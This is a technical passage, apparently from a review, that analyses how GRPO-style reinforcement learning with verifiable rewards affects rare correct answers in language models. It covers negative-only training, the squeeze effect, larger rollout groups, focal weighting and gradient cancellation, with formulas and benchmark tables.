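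Other results in the same experiment are weaker. On AIME 2024, GRPO and GRPO-N both scored 73.3 per cent at pass@256, and on AMC 2023 they differed by one problem. Yao and colleagues also tested GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), a relative of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. With GSPO, dropping the positive updates lowered AIME 2025 pass@256 from 60.0 to 53.3 per cent. Differences of a few problems on AIME therefore mean little. But other groups also found an advantage for negative-only training with the same model, which makes the result more credible. Negative-only training beat GRPO on this measure by 53.3 to 50.0 per cent in Zhu and colleagues' runs, and by 61.2 to 52.1 per cent in a rerun for *Beyond the Sampled Token*.

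Entropy under GRPO-N fell at first and then climbed well above the original model's. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that training could continue longer. But entropy rises whether the model spreads probability over good tokens or bad ones, so the increase is useful only if accuracy doesn't fall.

GRPO-N also changes how much each problem contributes to training. GRPO's penalty for a wrong answer grows with the share of correct answers in the group. Without positive updates, the earlier formula for surrogate rewards gives an average update, in large groups, of √(p/(1 − p)) times the gradient of the success rate p. The multiplier is 3 for a problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time and 0.1 for one it solves 1 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 and 10 under standard GRPO. GRPO-N therefore hardly trains on the hardest problems, which might help explain why the model keeps its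 rare successes on them.

Yao and colleagues suggest that penalising wrong answers has a further benefit, because it avoids reinforcing mistakes within correct answers. A correct answer can include mistakes that the model later repairs, such as code that crashes, and GRPO reinforces them along with the rest of the answer. Yao and colleagues found such cases among the training rollouts. Penalties have a similar problem, since a wrong answer usually contains correct steps, and penalising these can also make correct answers that share them less likely.

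### The squeeze effect

The main objection to this view is that the probability taken from a penalised token goes disproportionately to the token that is already most likely. *Beyond the Sampled Token* applies the term "squeeze effect", from Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), to RLVR. It proves in a lemma that when the penalised token is not the most likely one, the most likely token's logit rises the most.

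The one-step formula from earlier shows what happens to the probabilities. For a penalty with advantage −1, the change in an unsampled token j is

Δπ_j = ηπ_j(π_j + π_y − S)

where S is the sum of all the squared probabilities. Token j gains only if π_j is greater than S − π_y. In the four-token example S is 0.4568. With a step size of 0.1, penalising "expand" and penalising "factor" have these effects:

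| Token | Before | After penalising "expand" | After penalising "factor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.60 | 0.626 | 0.584 |
| expand | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.313 |
| square | 0.08 | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| guess | 0.02 | 0.0197 | 0.0203 |

When "expand" is penalised, "factor" gains all the probability that "expand" loses, plus a little from the two rare tokens, and entropy falls from 0.948 to 0.926. When "factor" is penalised, all three alternatives gain probability and entropy rises to 0.961.

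The second outcome holds whenever y is the most likely token. S is never larger than the highest probability, so the threshold is zero or negative, and penalising y raises the probability of every other token, to first order. The more likely alternatives still gain more, even relative to their starting probabilities. In the table, "expand" grows by 4.5 per cent and "guess" by 1.6 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues' picture of probability flowing to plausible alternatives therefore describes the logits accurately, and the probabilities only in some cases.

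Over many samples, the two effects work against each other. The model picks "factor" twice as often as "expand", but each penalty on "expand" moves its logit further. If all four tokens are equally bad, the flattening and the squeezing cancel exactly in the average update. Otherwise, the result depends on which tokens are worse than average. Negative-only training has the same average update as the full objective, so the earlier three-token example applies here. Penalties raise the probability of rare alternatives at prefixes where the model's first choice is wrong, but tend to lower it where the first choice is right and the second is wrong.

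Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and multiplied the advantages of selected tokens in wrong rollouts by 5. Strengthening the penalty on the most probable fifth of tokens raised entropy, and strengthening it on the least probable fifth lowered it. In correct rollouts, rewarding improbable tokens raised entropy and rewarding probable ones lowered it. These results match the formula's predictions, but the experiment did not track what happened to particular correct alternatives.

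### Several plausible continuations

The squeeze is weakest when no single token dominates. RRV and colleagues consider a prefix where the model splits most of its probability evenly among a few tokens, each starting a different approach to the problem. They show that penalising one of these tokens moves probability mainly to the others. Suppose three such tokens have probability 0.33 each and a nonsense token has the remaining 0.01. Penalising one of the three raises the probability of each of the other two by 0.110η and that of the nonsense token by about 0.0001η.

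They tried to create such prefixes before reinforcement learning. They prompted Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct to solve each of 7,112 school-level word problems in up to 64 ways, using problem-solving strategies from the mathematician George Pólya. They then fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions and applied GRPO. Fine-tuning alone, with up to four solutions per problem, raised average pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks only from 46.3 to about 47 per cent. After GRPO, however, the models trained on more varied solutions beat a model that had skipped fine-tuning by 2.3 to 6.6 points at pass@64, depending on the benchmark.

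Because GRPO also rewards correct answers, this doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. But it suggests that what reinforcement learning preserves depends heavily on how the starting model distributes probability. That would help explain why most successes of negative-only training come from Qwen models, which are strong in mathematics before reinforcement learning.

### Penalising the most likely token more

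*Beyond the Sampled Token* proposes CaSP (Candidate-aware Support Preservation), a training rule based on the squeeze effect. When a rollout is wrong, CaSP multiplies the penalty by 1.1 if the sampled token was the most likely one at that position, and leaves other penalties unchanged. When a rollout is correct, CaSP takes 1 per cent of the sampled token's target and divides it equally among the three most likely tokens. In the mathematics experiments, both changes apply only to the 20 per cent of positions in each answer with the highest entropy, where probability is most spread out among tokens.

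The paper compared CaSP with the one-sided methods on six mathematics benchmarks and two logic tests. Scores are percentages, given first for pass@1 and then for pass@k at the largest k, which is 256 for mathematics and 128 for logic.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Qwen2.5-7B, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 / 76.4 | 14.2 / 68.9 | 3.1 / 28.7 | 42.4 / 94.2 |
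| GRPO | 41.7 / 76.1 | 23.3 / 69.5 | 34.0 / 48.6 | 54.4 / 86.8 |
| Positive-only | 39.5 / 72.5 | 20.6 / 67.8 | 27.3 / 43.6 | 54.9 / 82.8 |
| Negative-only | 39.5 / 80.3 | 22.5 / 69.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 41.5 / 80.2 | 22.4 / 68.1 | 0.8 / 3.9 | 15.4 / 38.8 |
| CaSP | 43.4 / 80.5 | 24.0 / 70.8 | 34.6 / 55.1 | 58.4 / 92.1 |

The mathematics results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B support Zhu and colleagues' view. Negative-only training and Weighted-REINFORCE both kept about four points more coverage than GRPO. The benefit nearly disappeared for Llama. At pass@256, negative-only training beat GRPO by 0.2 points and Weighted-REINFORCE trailed GRPO by 1.4.

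CaSP scored highest on every measure except pass@128 on BBH, where the untrained model did better. On Qwen2.5-32B it scored 49.0 at pass@1 and 76.5 at pass@128 with a stronger setting, compared with 46.5 and 71.6 for GRPO. It also beat GRPO on two programming benchmarks, by 1.1 and 1.8 points at pass@16.

The best evidence about penalties comes from a test that strengthened the penalty on top-ranked tokens but left out the change for correct answers. Compared with GRPO, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@256 from 76.1 to 79.9 and its pass@1 from 41.7 to 42.8. The gain is large for a 10 per cent change to a small share of the updates, and repeated training runs would show how much of it is due to chance. The choice of positions also matters, since pass@1 dropped to 34.1 when CaSP acted on every token. At most positions the most likely token is the only sensible one, even in a wrong answer,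 so weakening it produces errors.

### Where penalties alone fail

Weighted-REINFORCE made the model worse at the logic puzzles, and its baseline of 0.91 is a likely reason. On a problem the model solves one time in ten, this baseline gives an average squared advantage of 0.74, compared with 0.09 for a baseline equal to the success rate. The expected update is the same, apart from a constant factor, but the noise is about eight times as large. Penalties rule out one wrong answer at a time, so they give little indication of what to write instead when nearly everything the model writes is wrong. In the positive-only run, which had a baseline of 0, the model learned these puzzles fairly well.

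The comparison was somewhat unfair to Weighted-REINFORCE, because CaSP began the logic experiments with 50 steps of ordinary GRPO. A similar start might have raised Weighted-REINFORCE's success rate enough for penalties to work.

Tang and colleagues found failures in mathematics as well. They trained each of three models on correct rollouts only, on incorrect rollouts only, and on both with DAPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either type alone, though less than with both, and training on incorrect rollouts only matched DAPO at pass@32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been fine-tuned on long reasoning, got worse with either type alone. Noise from a low success rate is a less obvious explanation for this result, since the model was already strong.

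With positive-only training, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess the answer without reasoning. With negative-only training, its reward fluctuated without steady progress, and it eventually produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbling to penalties that kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. Negative-only training scored highest on their measure of exploration, the share of short word sequences that had not appeared in earlier rollouts, but garbled text would also score well on that measure.

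A mixture of positive and negative updates worked better. Tang and colleagues scaled the positive or negative advantages by factors from 0.2 to 5 when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the ratio between them mattered more than their absolute size. Validation results were best when positive advantages had half the weight of negative ones. In their tests on three models, Weighted-REINFORCE also beat DAPO by 0.8 to 1.2 points in average accuracy over five reasoning benchmarks.

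Their method, A3PO, gives extra weight to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in correct ones, the two kinds that raised entropy in their experiments. It averaged 40.4, 48.7 and 63.4 per cent on the three models, compared with 36.3, 44.1 and 60.1 for DAPO. The extra weight has to fade during training, because performance collapsed when it was kept for too long.

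## The view that rare correct answers gain with more training or more samples

Training may lose rare correct answers simply because it stops too early or draws too few samples. Yao and colleagues argue that in longer runs, a rare but better token eventually overtakes the common ones. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for larger groups in *BroRL*, where they sample 512 rollouts per prompt instead of the usual 8 or 16.

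### Two stages of training

Yao and colleagues start from the expected-update theorem, in which a token's average logit change is proportional to its current probability. They consider a prefix after which the model often picks a good token or a bad token, but hardly ever picks a third token that is better than both.

In the first stage, called the exploitation stage, most groups contain only the good token and the bad one. The good token scores above the group's mean and gains probability, while the bad one loses it and the best token's probability barely changes. In the exploration stage, the good token already has most of the probability, so its growth slows. When the best token occasionally appears in a group with it, the good token scores below the group's mean and loses probability to the best one. On this account, short runs narrow the model's range because they end in the first stage,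 and training widens it only if the run is long enough to reach the second.

Yao and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated policy that chooses among three actions. Each step draws two actions, subtracts their mean reward from each one's reward to get its advantage, and updates the logits with a step size of 0.1. If the best action earns 1, the good one 0.5 and the bad one 0, the good action's advantage is +0.25 when drawn with the bad action and −0.25 when drawn with the best. In the simulation, the good action's probability rises, levels off and then falls as the policy shifts to the best action. The pattern was the same with up to 10 draws per step and in a version with four actions.

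Their experiments on language models show the first stage more clearly than the second. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@256 on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 88.0 to 72.6 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's pass@256 on AIME 2025 fell from 36.7 to 16.7 per cent after GRPO, and to 26.7 per cent after training that only penalised wrong answers. They report no GRPO run that recovered the lost coverage.

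### What happens when correct answers earn the same reward

The second stage in the simulation depends on the rare action having a higher reward than the common one. In RLVR, every correct answer gets a reward of 1. If the common and rare actions both get 1, a pair containing both has a mean reward of 1, so neither has an advantage and the policy does not change. The rare action gains probability only when it is paired with the bad action, and such pairs disappear as training succeeds.

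When the baseline is the policy's mean reward, a correct action's advantage equals the remaining probability of a wrong answer. In the earlier three-token example, the rare correct token fell from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent by the time the wrong token had fallen to 1 per cent. Both correct tokens then had an advantage of only 0.01, so further training does not restore the rare one.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that real rewards are 0 or 1, but argue that effective rewards still differ because of the importance ratio, which is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. This is not convincing, because GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio after subtracting the group's mean, so an advantage of zero stays zero. The ratio is also always positive, so it can't make the common token's advantage negative and the rare token's positive,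 as the second stage requires. They note in an appendix that the ratio leaves the sign of the advantage unchanged, and they set the ratio to about 1 in their theorem.

A better reason for unequal rewards is that a token is only one step in an answer, so its average reward depends on how often the model completes the answer correctly from there. Suppose a common opening leads to a correct answer 60 per cent of the time and a rare one does so 90 per cent of the time. The rare opening keeps an advantage even when the common one has nearly all the probability, so it eventually takes over under the exact average update. With a step size of 0.1, going from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes about 1,800 updates at that prefix. Starting from 0.1 per cent, it takes about 17,000. During those updates, the model is trained far more often on completing the common opening, which may close the gap in success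 rates before the rare opening catches up in probability.

With 0/1 rewards, the two-stage pattern cannot occur among complete answers to a single problem. If a common answer is correct, no rare answer can earn a higher reward, and if all the common answers are wrong, a rare correct answer has the highest reward from the start. Longer training can therefore help with problems the model still often fails, but there is no reason to expect it to bring back alternative solutions to problems the model has mastered.

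### Evidence from long runs

The main evidence for long training comes from ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning, 2025), a training recipe by several of the researchers behind *BroRL*. According to Yao and colleagues, ProRL's developers argued that earlier studies stopped after a few hundred steps, before new abilities could develop. The developers found that longer training could reach new regions of the solution space.

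Liu and colleagues describe a version of ProRL that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and generated reasoning puzzles. It periodically reset the reference model, the copy of the policy used to penalize drift. It also discarded groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, and raised the upper clipping limit, which lets improbable tokens gain more probability from each batch. Any of these choices could have widened the model's range, so ProRL's results do not show that rare tokens took over from saturated ones. Its gains also levelled off after about 3,000 steps.

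The maze experiments in *F-GRPO* show more directly that lost coverage can return. In GRPO runs of 20,000 steps, pass@k at large k fell early but often recovered later. Each maze had only one accepted route, so the recovery must have come from mazes where the model had been giving that route too little probability. 0/1 rewards allow this kind of late improvement.

### The mass-balance theorem

Liu and colleagues attribute ProRL's plateau to small groups. Their theorem gives the change in p, the total probability of all correct tokens at a prefix, from one update. It assigns each sampled token its reward once, however often it appeared in the group, and gives unsampled tokens a reward of 0. If correct tokens earn +1 and wrong ones −1, the first-order change is

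Δp = (η/G)[(1 − M)(1 − p)C_s + (1 + M)pW_s + M(pW_u − (1 − p)C_u)]

C_s and W_s are the sums of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct and sampled wrong tokens. C_u and W_u are the same sums for the unsampled correct and wrong tokens. M is the total probability of the sampled correct tokens minus that of the sampled wrong ones, so it lies between −1 and 1.

Each part of the bracket has a separate cause:

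- (1 − M)(1 − p)C_s comes from rewarding sampled correct tokens. It is never negative, and it grows with 1 − p, the probability that wrong tokens still hold.
- (1 + M)pW_s comes from penalising sampled wrong tokens. It is never negative either, and it grows with p, because correct tokens with more probability receive more of what the wrong ones lose.
- M(pW_u − (1 − p)C_u) comes from the unsampled tokens and can have either sign. When M is positive, the update lowers every unsampled logit in proportion to its probability. This helps if the largest unsampled tokens are wrong and hurts if they are correct. When M is negative, the effects reverse.

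The last part can outweigh the other two. Suppose two correct tokens have probabilities 0.60 and 0.10, a wrong one has 0.30, and the group contains only the 0.10 token. Rewarding it contributes +0.0027 to the bracket, but the unsampled part contributes −0.0045. The total probability of a correct token falls, because the large correct token loses more than the small one gains. (GRPO would skip this group because every reward in it is the same, but the theorem does not subtract a group mean.)

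Larger groups make such cases less likely. A token with probability π adds an average of

π²(1 − π)^G

to the unsampled sums, which is its squared probability times the chance that all G rollouts miss it. The same chance applies to a whole reasoning path. A path with a probability of 1 per cent appears at least once in 16 samples 15 per cent of the time, and in 512 samples 99 per cent of the time. As G grows, the unsampled part vanishes and p can only rise, for a small enough step.

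This guarantee covers the total probability of correct tokens and implies little about the rare ones. A token at 0.1 per cent has a 60 per cent chance of being absent from 512 samples, yet it adds less than a millionth to the unsampled sums. A rare correct token can lose probability even when the group includes every token. In that case, the theorem's update equals the exact average update apart from a constant factor, and that update lowers the probability of the rare correct token in the three-token example.

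### A simulation with 10,000 correct tokens

Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. They ran it for 1,000 steps at group sizes from 4 to 51,200. Larger groups raised the total probability of correct tokens faster. Some correct tokens lost probability when groups were small, but all of them gained when groups were very large.

The starting probabilities help explain this result. One correct token began at about 0.05 per cent, and the other 9,999 each began at about 0.0063 per cent. By the earlier formula, a correct token in this distribution loses probability if it starts below about 0.0038 per cent, and every correct token started above that threshold. The formula assumes plain gradient steps, while the simulation used AdamW. With a more uneven distribution, some correct tokens could have started below the threshold and lost probability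 even with larger groups.

The largest groups were also very large relative to the number of answers. At the start of training, an ordinary correct token has about a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 51,200 samples, compared with about 3 per cent in 512.

### Training with 512 rollouts

Liu and colleagues tested larger groups on a language model by continuing to train the ProRL model from its 3,000-step plateau with either 16 or 512 rollouts per prompt. The scores are average pass@1 in per cent on mathematics, programming and Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles.

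| Rollouts per prompt | Extra steps | Samples (millions) | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 4.4 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 134 | 14.1 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
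| 512 | 191 | 20.0 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The mathematics and puzzle scores stopped improving with 16 rollouts, while all three averages kept rising with 512. This was partly because the larger groups used the hardware more efficiently, generating 72.4 samples per second compared with 36.5. They were also less often unanimous, so 62 per cent of their samples were usable, compared with 41 per cent. But speed does not explain the whole difference, because the 512-rollout run was also ahead after a similar number of samples (11.2 million against 10.4 million).

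Across more than 10,000 problems, after about 140 hours of training, the average gain in pass@1 was only a third of a percentage point. The gain was highly significant in a paired test, but that test accounts for variation between problems, not between training runs.

The runs also differed in batch size and learning rate. The 512-rollout run used 128 prompts per step instead of 512, but its batches were still eight times as large. Liu and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so it was about 2.8 times as high. A run with 16 rollouts for each of 4,096 prompts, at that higher learning rate, would show how much of the gain came from the larger batch.

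The biggest gap in this evidence on rare answers is that all the scores are pass@1. They show that a model on a plateau can become more accurate, but not whether it kept or recovered uncommon solutions. Liu and colleagues also tested only two group sizes on a language model. Their simulation suggested that the benefit keeps growing with group size, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

### Correct answers that the group misses

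*F-GRPO* disputes this steady improvement. It considers a set of rare correct answers with total probability τ, on a problem with success rate p. The danger is a group that contains both correct and wrong rollouts, and so changes the policy, but none of the rare answers. The probability of such a group is

(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that no rollout is in the rare set. The other two remove the groups in which the rollouts are all correct or all wrong.

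Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p = 0.5 and gives a rare correct answer with probability τ = 0.01. The probability that a group of samples produces an update but includes no rare correct answer is 49 per cent for groups of two, 92 per cent for groups of eight, 72 per cent for groups of 32 and 0.6 per cent for groups of 512. It is lower for very small groups because they often produce no update, and for very large groups because they usually include rare correct answers. The usual group sizes fall where these misses are most common.

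An update can lower the probability of a rare correct answer that was not sampled, even when it raises the total probability of correct answers. In the three-token example, suppose a group contains the common correct token (probability 0.60) and the wrong token (0.38) but not the rare correct token (0.02). The mass-balance update then raises the total probability of a correct token by 0.216η/G but lowers that of the rare correct token by 0.0022η/G. About 96 per cent of that fall comes from normalisation, and the rest comes from the drop in the rare token's own logit.

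*F-GRPO* repeated the simulation of 128,000 tokens with a higher learning rate and group sizes from 2 to 131,072. It measured how much of their starting probability the correct tokens kept, without letting gains by some offset losses by others. The total probability of correct tokens rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most correct tokens lost probability to a few others. Only groups of 131,072, larger than the vocabulary, preserved nearly all of the starting probability. At the original learning rate, the same concentration appeared over 50,000 steps, so the 1,000-step simulation may have been too short to reveal it.

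Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO produced the same pattern. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and three tests outside mathematics. The last column gives the drop in log-likelihood per token for the rare correct answers described earlier.

| Group size | Mathematics | Other tests | Drop for rare correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2 / 75.0 | 18.0 / 67.3 | 0.19 |
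| 4 | 36.4 / 71.1 | 18.7 / 59.7 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 / 64.1 | 17.1 / 55.9 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 / 67.5 | 17.7 / 55.7 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 / 70.1 | 17.7 / 61.7 | 0.52 |

On mathematics, groups of 32 samples beat groups of eight at both pass@1 and pass@256, which supports the case for more samples. But groups of two kept the most coverage, and rare correct answers still lost probability with groups of 32, though less than with groups of eight.

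The probability of a miss cannot explain this pattern by itself. With 0/1 rewards, GRPO's average update on a problem has the same direction at every group size, because the few groups that include a rare answer push it up strongly enough to make up for the misses. Group size can still matter over many steps, because a run of misses makes a rare answer less likely and the next miss more probable, and because smaller groups give noisier updates. *F-GRPO* attributes the high coverage of groups of two mainly to how rarely they change the policy.

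### Giving easy problems less weight

Since groups of hundreds are expensive, *F-GRPO* proposes a remedy that keeps the group size fixed. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − p̂)^γ

where p̂ is the share of correct rollouts and γ is usually 0.5. In a group of eight, one correct rollout gives a weight of 0.94 and seven give 0.35. The idea comes from focal loss, a method in image recognition that reduces the influence of easy examples. With γ = 1, this is the earlier scheme that multiplies GRPO's advantages by the failure rate.

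The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 on the six mathematics benchmarks, with groups of eight. CISPO is a method related to GRPO that caps the importance ratio but keeps the token's gradient. The DAPO runs raised the upper clipping limit but did not discard groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong.

| Model | Algorithm | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 37.3 / 64.1 | 38.6 / 70.3 |
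| Qwen2.5-7B | DAPO | 39.4 / 69.3 | 40.5 / 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CISPO | 39.5 / 73.2 | 39.5 / 76.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 39.9 / 71.1 | 42.7 / 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO | 45.1 / 76.1 | 45.3 / 76.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | CISPO | 45.8 / 75.3 | 46.0 / 79.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 23.0 / 59.9 | 23.0 / 63.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DAPO | 24.3 / 54.2 | 24.8 / 62.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | CISPO | 24.1 / 58.0 | 24.5 / 59.7 |

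Pass@256 improved in all nine cases with no loss at pass@1. For Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, weighted training with groups of eight matched groups of 32 at pass@256, using a quarter of the rollouts. The researchers tried three values of γ for each case and kept the best, which gave the weighted runs a slight advantage.

Much of the improvement may come from smaller updates. The weighting reduces the average size of the advantages, and the GRPO run described earlier used a lower learning rate to match that reduction. That run scored close to the weighted method at pass@256 (69.2 against 70.3). Relative to the size of the gains, its gap was larger at pass@1 (37.8 against 38.6).

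The weighting also kept rare correct answers more likely than ordinary GRPO did. For each of 97 training problems, *F-GRPO* picked the five least likely correct answers from a sample of the original model's output. Their combined probability was higher with the weighting than without it on 89 of the problems. On 77, they also had a larger share of the total probability of the sampled correct answers. The weighting does this mostly by slowing training on problems the model already solves, as the advantages aimed at pass@k do. In the broader set of rare correct answers, log-likelihood still fell by 0.46 from the original model with the weighting, compared with 0.68 under ordinary GRPO.

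## The view that shared parameters decide which tokens move

The views so far all rest on analyzing a single prefix with its own logits. In a real model, prefixes share weights, so an update that makes "factor" more likely in one algebra problem also changes its probability in other problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, argue that these side effects often determine whether a token gains or loses probability, and that they direct credit to the parts of an answer that mattered. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that the same side effects can hold down the probability of correct answers.

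### A token's change as a sum over the batch

Suppose a batch contains N tokens, counting every position in every rollout. Let π_j be the probability of the token that the model wrote at position j, A_j its advantage, and g_j the gradient of log π_j with respect to all the model's weights. One gradient step with learning rate η moves the weights by (η/N) Σ_k A_k g_k. To first order, the change in log π_j is the dot product of g_j with that movement:

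Δ log π_j = (η/N) [A_j‖g_j‖² + Σ_{k≠j} A_k ⟨g_j, g_k⟩]

The first term is the token's own contribution, and it always has the same sign as the token's advantage. The second term sums the contributions of every other token in the batch. Each contribution depends on that other token's advantage and on the overlap ⟨g_j, g_k⟩, which is positive when raising one token's probability also raises the other's. A token in a correct answer loses probability if this sum is negative and larger in magnitude than the first term.

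Researchers call the table of such overlaps the neural tangent kernel. Yao and colleagues use the part of it for a single prefix and treat that part as nearly constant throughout training.

### Which tokens affect each other

Computing the overlap for all the weights is expensive, so both groups of researchers look mainly at the last layer. Before that layer, the network has condensed the prefix into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix to get the logits. The gradient of log π_j with respect to this matrix is the product of the hidden state and the prediction error r_j, a vector with 1 − π_j for the written token and minus the probability of each other token. (These are the same numbers as in the logit rule.) The overlap then splits into two factors:

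⟨g_j, g_k⟩ ≈ ⟨h_j, h_k⟩ × ⟨r_j, r_k⟩

The first measures how similar the two hidden states are, and the second how similar the two prediction errors are. If the model wrote the same token at both positions, Cheng and colleagues give the second factor as

(1 − π_j)(1 − π_k)

This is 0.81 if the token had a probability of 0.1 at both positions, and 0.0025 if it had 0.95 at both. Two uncertain uses of a token therefore affect each other more than 300 times as strongly as two confident ones. The exact factor also includes the product of each other token's probabilities at the two positions, summed over all those tokens. That sum is never negative, so the coupling is at least as strong as the short formula implies. When the two prefixes are identical, the exact factor is 1 − 2π_y + S, the bracket in the one-step formula for a sampled token.

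For two different tokens, the second factor is the overlap between the two distributions minus the probability of each token at the other's position. These terms are usually all close to zero at unrelated positions, but not at the same prefix. For example, "factor" and "expand", with their earlier probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, give a second factor of −0.44. This negative value is the competition between tokens that the single-prefix analysis describes.

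Suppose a correct rollout with an advantage of +1 contains the word "thus", which had a probability of 0.1. Two wrong rollouts, each with an advantage of −1, also contain "thus" at that probability. If all the hidden states have length 1 and a pairwise similarity of 0.6, the short formula gives an own term of 0.81 for "thus" in the correct rollout. The other two uses contribute 2 × 0.6 × (−0.81) = −0.97, so the word loses probability even in the correct rollout.

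### Token flipping

Cheng and colleagues measured every token's log-probability before and after single GRPO steps on three Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, which they call token flipping. Correct and wrong rollouts had almost the same shares of rising and falling tokens, and the changes were similar in size. When the researchers trained on the correct rollouts alone, most of the flipping disappeared, so it must come largely from the interaction between the two kinds of rollout.

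The count includes every log-probability change larger than one millionth, and many tokens in a solution are nearly certain. A token with probability 0.999 has an own factor of about one millionth, so even a weak effect from elsewhere can reverse its direction. These reversals therefore don't mean that half of the training is wasted. Reversals are also limited across the batch. If we multiply each token's change by its advantage and average over the batch, the formula above gives η times the squared length of the batch's gradient, which cannot be negative. A small plain gradient step therefore moves the batch as a whole in the direction of its advantages, even when many individual tokens do not move that way.

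To check that the coupling formula identifies the right tokens, Cheng and colleagues ran each update twice from the same weights, once in full and once with a chosen set of tokens left out of the loss. If a candidate token was more probable after the full update than after the partial one, the omitted tokens had boosted it. Random sets boosted the candidate in about 50 per cent of cases, and sets of uncertain uses of the same token boosted it in about 75 per cent. Under the formula, uses from wrong rollouts should lower the candidate's probability, so the 75 per cent also depends on how many of the omitted uses had positive advantages.

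This test used plain gradient descent. The first step of Adam, the usual optimizer, depends almost entirely on the sign of each weight's gradient, so using it would have hidden differences in strength between tokens. The result supports the formula but doesn't show how strong the coupling is in an ordinary training run.

### The cancellation hypothesis

Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the method assigns credit between rollouts but not within them. This is true of each token's own term in the gradient, but according to the cancellation hypothesis, summing these terms over the batch can still affect tokens in the same rollout differently.

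Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, with advantages of +1, and two are wrong, with −1. Every rollout contains "Let" once, in similar circumstances. The contributions to "Let" cancel, as they do for an opening token that a whole group shares. "Factor" appears in both correct rollouts and one wrong one, so its contributions add up to +1. A word that appears only in the wrong rollouts gets a negative total. In general, if m_i measures how strongly rollout i pushes in some direction, the total push is

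Σ_i A_i m_i = Σ_i A_i (m_i − m̄)

where m̄ is the group's average. The two sides are equal because GRPO's advantages add up to zero. Whatever all the rollouts share drops out, and what remains is proportional to the covariance between a feature and success. Cancellation also makes the update smaller and less noisy, because gradients that point the same way enter with opposite signs.

A smaller update isn't necessarily better, so Cheng and colleagues examined which tokens remained. Starting from the same weights and rollouts, they compared an update on only the correct rollouts with the full GRPO update, which also includes the wrong ones. The correct-only update mostly raised the probability of formatting and template tokens. In the full update, more of the increase went to nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link reasoning steps.

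They also estimated how much individual tokens contributed to success. For each token, they sampled 256 continuations from just before it and 256 from just after it, and compared the success rates. They divided the difference by one minus the token's probability, because some continuations from before the token choose it anyway. Tokens that GRPO had boosted had higher values on average than those it had suppressed, in both correct and wrong rollouts. The difference within each group matters because all correct rollouts to a given prompt have the same advantage, so a token's own advantage can't explain why the higher-value tokens tended to rise.

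The gap was small enough that Cheng and colleagues plot it in thousandths of a unit of reward. It was widest among the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, and it grew as the number of rollouts per prompt rose from one to eight. It shrank and sometimes reversed when nearly all the rewards in a batch were the same, as one would expect if it depends on opposing signals.

*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) gives a less favourable account of the same arithmetic. It treats whatever remains on a shared opening after imperfect cancellation as noise, and uses a teacher model to supply a steadier signal there. Both accounts can be right, because cancellation helps pick out what differs between the answers but does not show whether the shared part was good.

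### Keeping opposing signals in the same update

Cancellation requires a prompt's correct and wrong rollouts to be in the same update, but common training software often separates them. Cheng and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 128 prompts, then made four updates on 256 rollouts each. By default, their software divides the rollouts by token count to balance the computing load. This can scatter one prompt's rollouts over several updates, so the advantages within each update no longer add up to zero. Later updates can't fully restore the cancellation because the model has already changed.

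They made two modifications. The first keeps all rollouts for a prompt in the same update. The second collects rollouts until it can select a batch with enough correct and wrong ones. For two of the models, the batch had to contain equal numbers of each; for the third, at least a quarter had to be correct and at least a quarter wrong. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks.

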